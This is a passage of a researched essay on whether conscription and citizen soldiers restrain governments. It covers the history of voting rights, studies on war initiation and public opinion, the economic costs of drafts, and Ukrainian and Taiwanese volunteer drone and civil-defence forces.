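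Britain's 1918 act also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property requirement. Ingesson and colleagues attribute this mainly to women's war work. Yet many of the women who made shells were under 30 and still could not vote, which suggests Parliament was not simply repaying service. Women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, in peacetime.

In 1917 Canada's government needed conscripts and faced an election over whether to draft them, so it deliberately changed who could vote. One law gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including female nurses, Indigenous soldiers and soldiers under 21. Another gave it to soldiers' close female relatives and took it away from conscientious objectors and many citizens born in enemy countries. The government had good reason to expect the new voters to support conscription.

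France drafted Muslim men in Algeria from 1912, but most of them could not vote for the French parliament until 1945. The colonial government could force them to serve without needing their votes or consent.

Black Americans won the vote partly through military service, but most in the South later lost it. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the Civil War, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying the vote because of race. From the 1890s, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to exclude most Black men. As a result, many Black veterans of both world wars could not vote when they came home. The study does not cover this reversal because it leaves out the United States, where men could already legally vote before its data begin.

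### Muskets came centuries before mass voting

Some writers date the bargain much earlier than the nineteenth century. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026), an essay by an American army officer, argues that longbows and muskets made kings depend on common infantry, and that kings had to offer these men rights and a share in politics.

The dates fit this argument badly. English archers beat the French knights at Agincourt in 1415, but in 1430 England restricted the county vote to men with land worth at least 40 shillings a year. Infantry with firearms dominated European battlefields by the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before the first reform in Ingesson's data. Russia began conscripting peasants regularly in 1705 but did not abolish serfdom until 1861.

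Early musket armies may be a poor test of the bargain because they were too small to give ordinary people much leverage. Kings could hire foreigners or take men from the poorest families, and most of the population never served. States could put millions of men in the field only in the railway age, and even then conscription did not quickly bring Russians the vote. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874, fought a major war three years later, and held no national election until 1906, after another war and a revolution.

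So needing soldiers was not enough to make a government grant the vote. People also needed some way to make their service hard to get, such as parties, unions, strikes or a parliament that already had some power. If so, a government that stops needing soldiers will not necessarily take the vote away, because those pressures may survive.

### Does conscription make governments slower to fight?

Margulies looked for restraint in governments' actions by counting the disputes each country started. A dispute here means a threat, display or use of military force against another state, and a "forceful" dispute involves at least a seizure, attack or clash. Counting disputes captures far more events than counting full-scale wars, which are rare.

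His main tests used 10,781 country-years and adjusted for democracy, the number of neighbours, recent wars, alliances, military strength and other differences. Conscription alone did not make countries less likely to start a dispute. Countries with a larger share of their people in uniform started more disputes.

The raw counts show the same pattern. A large army here is one in the top 5 per cent by military participation rate, which means more than about 2.1 per cent of the population:

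| Type of army | Country-years | Forceful disputes started | Disputes per country-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, conscript | 616 | 212 | 0.34 |
| Large, volunteer | 89 | 14 | 0.16 |
| Smaller, conscript | 8,047 | 1,078 | 0.13 |
| Smaller, volunteer | 4,966 | 570 | 0.11 |

These figures do not show that large conscript armies cause conflict. A country with dangerous neighbours has reason to draft more people and will probably get into more disputes anyway. Israel, for example, has a large conscript army and started more than one forceful dispute a year on average.

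Margulies did find limited evidence that, when the same large share of the population was serving, countries with conscripts were less likely to start forceful disputes than countries with volunteers. But the difference appeared only once about 4 per cent of the population was serving, and in more than 97 per cent of country-years the share was 3 per cent or less. Four per cent of the American population would be about 13.6 million people, roughly ten times today's active-duty force. Volunteer armies almost never get that large, so the comparison relies on a handful of cases.

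For the United States in 2011, his model gave a 22 per cent chance of starting a forceful dispute within the year. Adding conscription without changing the army's size raised this to 24.5 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. He also found no sign that conscription restrained democracies, where an angry public should matter most.

A draft can also make war easier. Warren, in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, built a mathematical model in which people differ in how much they gain from a war and how much they would lose by serving. The model predicts more wars with an all-conscript army where a government needs only weak support to fight, presumably because a minority who want war can make others fight it. Where a government needs strong support, it predicts more wars with a volunteer army. This might help explain why studies that pool very different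 countries find no consistent effect.

### What a draft does to opinion

Surveys give better support to the idea that people dislike wars fought by conscripts. *Drafting Support for War* (Horowitz and Levendusky, 2011) found in an experiment with Americans that conscription lowered support for war, and attributed this to self-interest.

Later experiments complicated that explanation. *Citizens to Soldiers* (Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner, 2022) compared support for a mission fought by the standing volunteer force, by conscripts or by mobilised reservists. Conscription again reduced support, but calling up reservists did not, even though it should also affect more families and suggest a bigger war. People who expected the mission to burden them personally were no less supportive than others, so many may simply think it is wrong to force people to fight.

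A draft's effect on support for war also depends on party. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about sending troops to defend South Korea. The prospect of a draft significantly reduced support among Democrats, but by less if they learned that it would share the burden more equally. A draft made no difference to Republicans' support. A fair draft might therefore restrain a president less than an unfair one, at least where voters care about fairness.

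The Vietnam draft lottery provides evidence about how a real risk of being drafted affects people's politics. In December 1969 the government drew birth dates at random, and men with low numbers were to be called up first. In *Caught in the Draft*, Erikson and Stoker (2011) studied about 260 men whom researchers had first interviewed as high-school students in 1965. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic, whether or not they served. They still viewed the war less favourably in 1997, according to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*.

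Between 2014 and 2016, Green, Davenport and Hanson surveyed men from the draft lottery years and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of attitudes (*Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, 2018). A very large database of registered voters also showed no difference in party registration or turnout. The effect may have faded with age, or the earlier result may have been partly due to its small sample. Either way, the risk of being drafted probably changed men's views while they faced it, but this is not good evidence of a lasting check on governments.

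Politicians also respond to the draft when their own families are at risk. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compared members of Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, across the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Members voted for conscription measures about 58 per cent of the time, and having a draft-age son lowered this by 7 to 11 percentage points, according to Tufts Now's *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians' Votes* (2024). Their support rose again once the son was too old for the draft.

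This is strong evidence that personal stakes change votes, because a child's sex is close to random. But the votes were mostly about who had to serve, and the same members were no less hawkish on measures unrelated to the draft. They may have cared more about keeping their sons out of a war than about stopping it.

Who faces the draft can also affect how a government fights. *Conscription Systems, Political Survival, and Battlefield Deaths* (Atkinson, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) found that countries whose drafts spared politically valuable groups suffered about 13,000 more battle deaths per war, nearly three times the baseline. During the Vietnam War, death rates had been 32 per cent higher in American counties without competitive elections than in counties with them. The gap closed after the draft lottery began. The lottery probably made the burden more equal, but it is harder to credit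 with the overall fall in deaths, since President Nixon had started withdrawing troops months earlier.

### War without soldiers at risk

The Small Wars Journal essay argues, without presenting data, that uncrewed forces will let governments wage "perpetual, frictionless warfare" because voters will no longer see soldiers come home in coffins. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses a mathematical model to make a more cautious claim, that autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering its economic cost or increasing its political benefits. It also measured public opinion in Russia and found that using robots made no significant difference to support for a military intervention.

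American experiments on public support for drone attacks have given mixed results. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, found moderately more support for drone attacks than for attacks by ground troops, but no clear difference between drones and piloted aircraft. People also remained reluctant to back missions that were likely to fail. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that people were treating the choice of weapon as a clue about the mission. When they told people that the weapon had been chosen because of the weather, drones and ground troops got equal support.

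The effect on decision-makers may be larger. Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran wargames with national security professionals and found that drones led them to use force more often but also limited escalation. A government that loses a machine has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot. Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous (Dizikes 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*).

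Researchers have measured survey answers and choices in exercises, mostly about limited strikes with remotely piloted aircraft. We can still only infer whether a government with a largely autonomous army would start more wars. Margulies's results don't settle this because he compared conscripts with volunteers, both of whom can die in war. Removing nearly all the human risk could matter much more than changing how an army recruits.

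A government can remove that risk only if its enemy cannot strike back effectively. Both sides in Ukraine use huge numbers of drones, yet the war has killed well over a hundred thousand soldiers.

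## What do conscription and large reserves cost?

Keeping 100,000 more part-time citizen soldiers than it needs for defence would probably cost a country like Switzerland between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of GDP a year. If it drafted them, the government's budget would include only part of the cost, because conscripts bear much of it themselves in lost time and earnings.

### The hidden tax on conscripts

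Suppose an army pays a conscript $12,000 a year, but he would have volunteered only for $35,000 or more. The $23,000 difference is his conscription tax. The pay he would have required depends on what he could earn as a civilian and how much he dislikes military life.

Poutvaara and Wagener (2007), in *Conscription*, argue that the real cost of drafting someone is the pay that would have persuaded him to join, whatever the government pays him. They cite an estimate that Belgium's former draft cost twice as much as the budget showed. Kaitila and Määttänen (2021), in *Asevelvollisuuden kustannukset*, point out that the cost of Finnish conscripts' time does not appear directly in the state budget.

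A draft that ignores willingness also puts the wrong people in uniform. Imagine ten young people who would serve for a year for $10,000, $15,000, $20,000 and so on up to $55,000. The army needs four of them. To hire four volunteers, it has to offer $25,000, and it pays all four the same. If it offers only $12,000, one person volunteers and a lottery picks three of the other nine, who on average would have wanted $35,000:

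| | Four volunteers | One volunteer, three draftees |
|---|---|---|
| Army's wage bill | $100,000 | $48,000 |
| Pay the four would have needed to join | $70,000 | $115,000 on average |
| Conscription tax | None | $69,000 on average |

The draft costs society $45,000 more than hiring volunteers, even though it takes $52,000 less from the budget, because the lottery picks some people who give up much more by serving. The volunteers receive $30,000 more than they needed to enlist, but that money is a transfer from taxpayers to soldiers, not a cost to society. If the draft happened to take the three most willing people, it would cost society $70,000, the same as hiring.

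Walter Oi, an economist who studied the draft for the Pentagon in the 1960s, estimated the conscription tax from 1965 data. *Walter Oi and His Contributions to the All-Volunteer Force* (Warner and Hogan, 2014) reports his calculation that new soldiers' pay would have to rise by 68 per cent to replace the draft. That would have raised military payroll from $12.6 billion to $16.1 billion a year. He put the tax at $826 million, but called this a lower bound because he had assumed that the draft took the men who minded serving least.

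Economists working for the Gates Commission assumed, more realistically, that men with more to lose would try harder to avoid the draft but would not always succeed. They estimated the cost at $2.1 billion, or 51 per cent of what draftees and reluctant volunteers could have earned as civilians, which was more than three times the tax rate other citizens paid. Warner and Hogan estimate about $3.4 billion for a completely random draft.

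Avoiding a draft is expensive too. The Commission's researchers thought American men's efforts to avoid service cost more than the conscription tax. According to Poutvaara and Wagener, more than 90 per cent of eligible men in Russia avoided the draft in the 2000s by going to university, paying bribes, getting fake medical certificates or not turning up.

Volunteers also stay longer than draftees, so the army has fewer people to train. Draftees served two years during the Vietnam War, compared with an average first term of about four and a half years for volunteers (Warner, Miller and Asch, 2007, *Economics and the All-Volunteer Force*). The Gates Commission estimated that having fewer soldiers in training would let the United States cut its force by 6 per cent without making it less ready.

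Conscripts look cheap to commanders, who therefore tend to use too many people and too little equipment. Warner and colleagues count this as waste, and add that after the American draft ended, the higher cost of junior soldiers encouraged the services to buy equipment that needed fewer operators. Anyone who values soldiers' power to refuse, though, may want the extra people. Making an army pay the full price of its soldiers is efficient, but it also gives the army a reason to depend on fewer of them.

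### When a draft costs less than volunteers

Milton Friedman, a member of the Gates Commission and a leading opponent of the draft, conceded in 1967 that volunteers might be the worse choice for a very large force. A volunteer army needs more tax revenue than a conscript army of the same size, and the difference grows quickly as the army expands. Taxes do harm beyond the money they take, because people change how much they work and invest to pay less. Warner and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar of American federal revenue causes another 30 to 40 cents of this harm.

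Dwight Lee and Richard McKenzie developed this argument in 1992, after finding that all twelve introductory textbooks they checked treated volunteer forces as inherently more efficient. The same ten young people can show how it works, if each extra dollar of tax does 35 cents of damage:

| People needed out of ten | Extra wage bill for volunteers | Damage from the extra taxes | Extra cost of a lottery picking the wrong people |
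|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $52,000 | $18,200 | $45,000 |
| 6 | $138,000 | $48,300 | $50,000 |
| 9 | $342,000 | $119,700 | $20,000 |

It is clearly better to rely on volunteers if the army needs four people and to use a draft if it needs nine. This is because the army has to offer $50,000 to attract the ninth volunteer, and it has to pay the other eight the same. A lottery that takes almost everyone also can't pick many of the wrong people.

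John Warner and Beth Asch argued in 1996 that draftees are less productive than volunteers, which raises the size a force must reach before a draft is cheaper. Evasion and high turnover raise it further. Most armies today take a small part of each age group, so volunteers are probably cheaper for them. A militia that trains nearly everyone, as Andrew Fletcher wanted in 1698, comes much closer to the size at which conscription is cheaper.

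### What service does to earnings

Comparing the earnings of men who served with those of men who didn't can be misleading. American veterans of the Second World War earned more than other men, but almost entirely because men with better prospects had been more likely to serve.

The economist Joshua Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery, which assigned numbers at random, to estimate how military service affected later earnings. White men born in 1950 whose numbers made them eligible for the draft were about 16 percentage points more likely to have served than those with higher numbers, and in 1981 they earned about $440 less on average. If the lottery affected earnings only through military service, dividing the second figure by the first gives a loss of about $2,700 per veteran. In his 1990 study, Angrist estimated that white veterans lost about 15 per cent of their earnings in the early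 1980s.

Two follow-ups in 2011 found that the earnings gap narrowed over time and disappeared about 30 years after the men served, according to Adema, Poutvaara and colleagues (2024), in *Volkswirtschaftliche Kosten einer Wiedereinführung der Wehrpflicht oder eines sozialen Pflichtjahres*, a report for the ifo Institute in Munich. The veterans caught up in yearly earnings but never recovered what they had lost in the meantime.

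Peacetime service is a better guide than wartime service to the cost of a militia, because war can also damage soldiers' health. Guido Imbens and Wilbert van der Klaauw estimated the effect of service on earnings using changes in Dutch policy that made men born in some years more likely to serve. About ten years after leaving the army, former conscripts earned 5 per cent less than men of the same age who had not served, which is roughly what a man might lose by having one year less of work experience. A later Dutch study found that conscription made the men it affected nearly 4 percentage points less likely to get a degree and lowered their earnings by 3 to 4 per cent.

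The loss of earnings from conscription falls mainly on men who would otherwise have earned a lot. In Denmark, which chose conscripts by lottery, service cost these men up to $23,000 over a lifetime, while men with weaker prospects had no measurable loss. In Portugal, men with little education earned more after serving.

A newer German study, Daelen's *Did you serve?* (2025), found instead that service raised the early-career wages of highly educated men. It compared men born just before and just after the school-entry cutoff date, which affected whether they finished school before Germany suspended the draft in 2011. But German service lasted only six to nine months by then, and early-career wages are a weak guide to lifetime earnings. A short period of service may do much less harm than a full year, which would make a part-time militia cheaper than the Dutch figures suggest.

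### Growth, and ifo's estimates for Germany

If many people start their studies and careers late, the whole economy should produce less. Morten Lau, Poutvaara and Wagener simulated an economy in which everyone serves for a year when young. Long-run output was up to 1 per cent lower, depending on how much the state underpaid its conscripts.

With Katarina Keller, they also compared rich countries between 1960 and 2000 and estimated that replacing conscription with a volunteer force would raise yearly growth by about a quarter of a percentage point or more. Over 40 years, that would make an economy about 10 per cent larger, a gain ten times the largest loss in their simulation. The comparison probably also reflects other differences between countries with and without a draft, so the simulation is more reliable.

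Adema and colleagues used a similar model to estimate what a new draft would cost Germany. In the model, people choose how much to study, work and save over their whole lives. Conscripts serve for twelve months and receive the equivalent of €1,000 a month after tax, including food and lodging, or 42 per cent of what they could earn elsewhere. The alternative is to recruit the same number of volunteers at normal market pay:

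| Share of age group | People a year | Lost consumption with a draft | Lost consumption with volunteers | Extra state spending with a draft | Extra state spending with volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39,000 | €3.9bn | €2.9bn | €0.6bn | €1.5bn |
| 25% | 195,000 | €19.5bn | €14.1bn | €3.2bn | €7.7bn |
| 100% | 780,000 | €78.7bn | €56.0bn | €12.8bn | €30.5bn |

Conscripts would cost the government less than half as much as volunteers. But the public would lose about €100,000 of consumption for each conscript, compared with a little over €70,000 for each volunteer. Most of the difference is because conscripts start studying and saving later.

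The model is least convincing for the largest force. It assumes that ordinary market pay would attract as many volunteers as the army wanted, even if it tried to recruit everyone. The army would have to pay the most reluctant people far more, so the model can't reproduce the result that Lee and McKenzie described. It also leaves out the cost of selection, administration, housing, training and equipment. The German forces already needed about €67 billion of building work in 2025.

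The burden would be very uneven. If Germany drafted 5 per cent of each age group, conscripts would consume 2.7 per cent less over their lives, while everyone else would consume about the same as before, according to the ifo Institute's *Economic Costs of Reintroducing Conscription or a Compulsory Social Year* (2024). Poutvaara and Wagener (2007), in *To draft or not to draft?*, think the uneven burden explains much of conscription's political appeal, because a new draft saves older people taxes at the expense of the young and later generations.

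Germans may also support a draft partly because they think it is cheap. Adema and colleagues report that about half or more of respondents in recent surveys favoured one. But when researchers asked households in early 2023 to choose between defence measures with prices attached, the average household was willing to pay about €50 a year to avoid conscription and about €75 a year for an army 25 or 50 per cent larger.

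### What 100,000 unneeded soldiers would cost

Switzerland's militia is the best guide to what a part-time force costs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für eine engagierte Schweiz (Service-citoyen-Initiative)»* (2024), the government's case against a universal citizen service, put income compensation for people doing service at CHF 806 million in 2022. Insurance for those who fell ill or were injured cost about CHF 163 million in 2023. The exemption tax brought in about CHF 165 million.

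The income compensation also covers civil protection and civilian service. It comes from a fund that employers and workers pay into, so it does not appear in the army's budget. The fund normally replaces 80 per cent of earnings, which suggests that people in service lose around CHF 1 billion in wages a year before compensation. This figure is rough because recruits without a job receive a flat rate. The Swiss Federal Council expected absences from work to be very costly if service became universal, but did not estimate the cost.

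Suppose a country with Swiss wages and a GDP of CHF 850 billion, about the same as Switzerland's, kept 100,000 lightly equipped part-time soldiers purely to make its government depend on them. Each would serve the Swiss total of 245 days over ten years, or 24.5 days in an average year. The other figures are illustrative guesses:

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | 2.45 million days at CHF 200 | CHF 490m |
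| Full-time instructors and support staff | 2,000 people at CHF 150,000 | CHF 300m |
| Food, lodging, transport and ammunition | CHF 60 for each day of service | CHF 147m |
| Equipment | CHF 20,000 per soldier, lasting ten years | CHF 200m |
| Total | | CHF 1,137m |

The total is about 0.13 per cent of GDP, or CHF 11,400 per soldier. Service days include weekends, so CHF 200 a day is about CHF 6,000 a month. If every item cost twice as much, the force would cost 0.27 per cent of GDP. A state that wanted 100,000 soldiers available in an emergency might have to enrol 140,000, the number VBS considers necessary, at a cost of about 0.19 per cent of GDP.

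To have the same share of its people in the force, the United States would need about 3.7 million part-time soldiers. At 0.13 per cent of GDP, they would cost roughly $40 billion a year, a small fraction of what the country already spends on defence.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest burden left out of cost estimates may be keeping the government dependent on conscripts and reservists. If it had machines that could do the same work, it could use them and leave the soldiers at home. To depend on people, it would have to give up some of those machines or accept limits on their use, and a country with a dangerous neighbour might find that a far greater burden than maintaining the soldiers.

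The estimate includes lost work but not how much people dislike serving, so it understates the conscription tax. It also leaves out delayed studies, injuries, barracks and the effort of catching people who don't turn up. If the state paid for everything through taxes, and Swiss taxes did as much economic damage as American ones, that damage would add CHF 340–450 million to the cost.

Compulsion might also be harder to justify in law. International law bans forced labour but makes an exception for military service. The Swiss Federal Council doubted whether a universal citizen service would comply with the ban, because many people would do work unrelated to security. A government might also struggle to rely on the exception for soldiers it openly said it did not need.

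The soldiers would still have some value even if the army could manage without them. They could help after floods and serve as a reserve if the machines failed or the generals had misjudged the next war.

Supporters of conscription also say it brings people from different backgrounds together. The Swiss Federal Council accepted that a citizen service could help with social and cultural integration, but gave no measurements. The best evidence comes from Norway, where Henning Finseraas and colleagues randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms. Soldiers from the majority population who lived with someone from an ethnic minority became more trusting of immigrants. The result supports close contact between groups, which an army creates only if it drafts from every group and does not sort recruits by background.

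A Swedish study found that military service increased later crime, especially among men from poorer families, apparently because of the people they spent time with in the army. Danish research found less evidence of this effect. In Cyprus, military service seems to have improved students' later academic results.

Vincenzo Bove, Riccardo Di Leo and Marco Giani studied men in 15 European countries that had ended the draft. Men just old enough to have faced it trusted their country's institutions less than men who were just too young. This counts against the hope that service makes people feel closer to the state, though people who want soldiers to question a government's orders may not see lower trust as a cost.

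## Can volunteers with drones restore a citizen force?

Cheap drones have let Ukrainian civilians build some of their country's most effective military units. Those units now answer to the state, which also pays for most of their drones and runs the software that helps them find targets. Taiwan's private civil defence groups are more independent, but they have no weapons. Neither country has produced a citizen drone force that could stop its own government.

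### From home workshops to brigades

Aerorozvidka, whose name means aerial reconnaissance, began in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. AIN.Capital (2022) describes its founders as volunteers without official status who used commercial drones to gather intelligence and support the army's fire. The public paid for the first drones, and the armed forces took in the group a year later, according to DroneXL (2022). So the volunteers at first owned their drones and footage, but they needed the army's guns to hit most targets.

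In 2016 Aerorozvidka started Delta, a live digital map of friendly and enemy positions. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023, and the defence sector had officially adopted it by August 2024, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Aerorozvidka is still a civic organisation, but it gave up Delta, the part of its work that other units most depended on.

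When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 100,000 people joined the Territorial Defence Forces within weeks. This new branch of the armed forces was meant to let reservists defend their own regions, like a classic militia. In May parliament allowed commanders to send members of the force to combat zones elsewhere, much as Congress had allowed the National Guard to be sent beyond its home states.

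One of the territorial soldiers was Robert Brovdi, a businessman who commanded a rifle platoon. In June 2022 he founded a reconnaissance unit called Madyar's Birds, which grew into a drone brigade, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *414th Separate Brigade of Unmanned Strike Aviation Systems*.

In July 2022 Ukraine's military still had no official drone unit. The government launched an "Army of Drones" campaign that asked people abroad to donate money or their own drones (The Next Web, *Here's how you can help build Ukraine's drone army*, 2022). That October two Ukrainians, Serhiy Prytula and Serhii Sternenko, raised $9.6 million in 24 hours for attack drones (Fortune, 2022). By the time Sternenko's team of five became the Sternenko Foundation in January 2025, it had supplied more than 145,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera.

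Donations gave commanders a source of supplies outside their own ministry, and donors could choose which units to help. But donors had no say over how a unit used its drones, and they depended on foreign factories. Of the first 877 drones that the Army of Drones ordered, at least 432 were Chinese, according to Mind's *Army of Drones has already collected UAH 1 billion for drones*. Many volunteers assembled drones at home, but *Game of drones* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, notes that Ukrainian makers also relied on China for motors, batteries and electronics.

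### How the state took over

At first the Ukrainian state could not buy an FPV drone through official channels, because the military's equipment list had no name for one. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* calls volunteer fundraising a stopgap and describes how a separate state budget replaced it. That budget began at 30 billion hryvnias (UAH) in 2023. By 2025, about UAH 165 billion (roughly $4 billion) was going to drones and similar technology, nearly a third of all spending on weapons. OSW puts the 2025 figure at UAH 775 billion, and much of the spending is secret, so the true amount is uncertain.

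Almost 700 Ukrainian units can buy equipment directly from companies, and local authorities gave units UAH 16 billion in 2023. This spreads supply across many buyers and producers, which would make it harder for a few people to seize. But the money is mostly public, and the ministry decides which equipment is on the approved list.

In June 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military. Brovdi took command in mid-2025, replacing Vadym Sukharevskyi, who had proposed the branch and had considerable authority among soldiers. OSW thinks the commander-in-chief did not want to work with Sukharevskyi and preferred Brovdi, who had no support in the defence establishment and would depend entirely on his superior. If so, a man from the volunteer movement got the job partly because he had no independent power base.

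By mid-2026 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had only 2.5 per cent of the military's personnel but accounted for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets, according to the headline of *Сили безпілотних систем*, a report by Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service. That is about 21 times as many hits per person as in the rest of the military. The comparison favours the drone crews, since the rest includes medics, cooks and the infantry who hold the line in front of them. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reported the branch's claim that it hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November.

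Brave1, a government technology platform launched in April 2023, runs a points system that ties a unit's supplies to its results. A unit submits video of a hit, Brave1 verifies it and awards points, and the unit spends them in an online market. The state then pays the manufacturer. In August 2025, hitting a tank earned 8 points and hitting an enemy drone pilot earned 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuating the wounded.

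More than 400 units have used the current version, which began in August 2025. In less than a year they ordered equipment worth more than UAH 33 billion, including over 500,000 drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

The system lets soldiers choose their own equipment, and they probably know better than a ministry what works. It also lets the government quietly influence what units try to hit, by changing how many points each target is worth. A unit that held its fire would earn fewer points and so get fewer drones through the system.

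According to Snake Island Institute, the ministry trains AI models to recognise targets using images that soldiers have uploaded to Delta. Operators are therefore helping to build software that may one day make their own skill less scarce.

The Ukrainian state does not control everything it needs. Its units rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. In September 2022 SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, refused to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack by sea drones. So some of the power that volunteers lost went to a foreign businessman rather than to the Ukrainian government.

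Centralisation is continuing. In December 2026 Ukraine was setting up a permanent command to plan and carry out strikes deep inside Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026). A regiment that already specialises in such strikes grew out of a few officers' experiments. One of its founders says in Ukrainska Pravda's *They set targets deep inside Russia on fire* (2025) that he first came across a drone in 2021, when volunteers gave his unit one.

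### Civilians who defend their own towns

The people who shoot down Russia's Shahed attack drones far from the front look more like a traditional militia. The Washington Post's *Drones swarm Kyiv every night* describes a volunteer unit led by Serhii Sas, a 67-year-old former judge of Ukraine's Constitutional Court. The army supplied bullets and guns, including a twin machine gun from 1944, and the volunteers bought their own helmets, uniforms and food.

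In June 2025 the government began an experiment that gave such volunteers a more formal status. Groups can use drones, aircraft and personal weapons, and only people who are not liable for mobilisation can join, according to Ukrainian News' *Volunteers will be able to shoot down enemy UAVs* (2025). Members can earn up to UAH 100,000 a month, depending on how much they take part. The experiment can last only as long as martial law, and no more than two years (UNN, *Volunteers will help shoot down enemy drones*). Local councils may fund the groups, but the Air Force commands them.

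Companies have been able to form similar groups since November 2025. Members must be employees with no criminal record who have passed a check by the security service (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Strengthening air defense*). The state pays nothing extra. Since March 2026 companies have also been able to borrow weapons that combat units are not using, if the Air Force approves (ArmyInform, *The government has strengthened the capabilities of private air-defense groups*, 2026).

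AFP reported 16 authorised companies in April 2026, and by mid-October there were nearly 100. They had formed about 50 groups and destroyed more than 60 targets, but only six companies had groups on combat duty, according to bigmir)net's *Майже 100 компаній приєднались до приватної ППО* (2026). The private groups' contribution was still tiny compared with the nearly 1,000 drones Russia had launched in a single day that March.

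These volunteers have civilian jobs, and some could quit more easily than a soldier could. But threatening to quit gives them little leverage, because the drones they shoot at would then hit their own towns and workplaces. The Air Force also chooses their targets.

Volunteers lost control of data and command well before they stopped raising money:

| Force | Supply | Communications and targeting data | Command |
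|---|---|---|---|
| Aerorozvidka, 2014 | Volunteers and donors | Volunteers' own footage | Volunteers, working with the army |
| Crowdfunded units, 2022 | Donors and the army | Private satellite links, and a map that volunteers had built | Armed forces |
| Units in the points system, from 2025 | State pays and units choose | Private satellite links, and the state's map | Armed forces |
| Community air defence, from June 2025 | State, councils and volunteers | Air Force | Air Force |
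| Company air defence, from November 2025 | Companies, with army loans | Air Force | Air Force |

### Taiwan's conscripts and civil defence groups

Fearing a Chinese invasion, Taiwan lengthened compulsory service at the start of 2024 from four months to a year for men born in 2005 or later. Many of these men postpone service to study, so the defence ministry expected only about 9,100 one-year conscripts in 2024, rising to nearly 54,000 in 2029. The conscripts' training includes drones, and their main job is to guard infrastructure and defend territory behind the professional forces.

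In June 2024 Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te set up a committee on "whole-of-society defence resilience", which covers shelters, medical care, energy, supplies and communications. The government planned to train about 400,000 civilians to help in an emergency. In late 2025 it began sending a crisis handbook to some 9.8 million households, telling them to treat any report of Taiwan's surrender as false.

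Kuma Academy, a private group founded in 2021, teaches first aid, evacuation and how to spot disinformation. In 2022 the businessman Robert Tsao promised it NT$600 million, about $20 million, to train three million people in three years. He offered another NT$400 million to train 300,000 marksmen. The academy has taught tens of thousands of people, which is a large number for a private group but a small fraction of three million. Forward Alliance, another private group, runs courses in emergency medicine and disaster response.

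Taiwan restricts private guns tightly, and the planned force of marksmen never formed. Civilians can learn to fly drones at private schools, but they must register any drone of 250 grams or more and have no right to arm one. Taiwan's independent volunteers are therefore unarmed, unlike its conscripts, who answer to the state. The volunteers could still make an occupation harder by keeping people fed, treated and informed without the occupier's help.

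The volunteers have also become part of a party dispute. Kuma's co-founder Puma Shen entered parliament for the ruling Democratic Progressive Party in 2024, and Tsao helped lead the 2025 campaign to recall opposition lawmakers. All 31 recall votes against members of the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, failed. Opposition critics say such groups are close to the ruling party and spread fear of war. Supporters reply that China's threats cause the fear. China sanctioned Kuma, Shen and Tsao in October 2024, and Chinese police began investigating Shen a year later.

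In November 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) that included some 200,000 drones. The opposition parties, which control parliament, repeatedly kept it off the agenda that winter. Even a large group of trained drone pilots would depend on parliament to fund their equipment.

### Would drone operators have bargaining power?

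The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that even unpopular governments may soon be able to produce weapons, and that robots may follow orders human soldiers would refuse. A reader replied that drones could have the opposite effect. The reader attributed democracy to well-trained soldiers of middling wealth, a class "large enough that a vote is necessary to determine how to please it", and suggested that skilled drone pilots could be such a class. Another reader added that Athens may have owed its democracy partly to the ordinary men who rowed its warships.

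The optimistic case depends on how many operators a country needs. If it needs hundreds of thousands, and they have to use their own judgement, a government has good reason to keep them content. But Ukraine's specialised drone branch is a small part of its military, though many other brigades also have drone crews. A small group with rare skills can bargain hard, as Israel's reserve pilots did in 2023, but it may bargain for itself rather than for the public. Large numbers may not be enough either, since infantry with muskets went centuries without winning the vote.

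The argument against the optimists is that an operator's power is limited by the supply of drones and the signals that guide them. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of the drones both sides used in 2024. Pilots can avoid jamming by steering through a fibre-optic cable, but about 90 per cent of the cable on the market comes from China. The other remedy is software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, which reduces the need for a skilled pilot and makes the force depend more on the software's owner.

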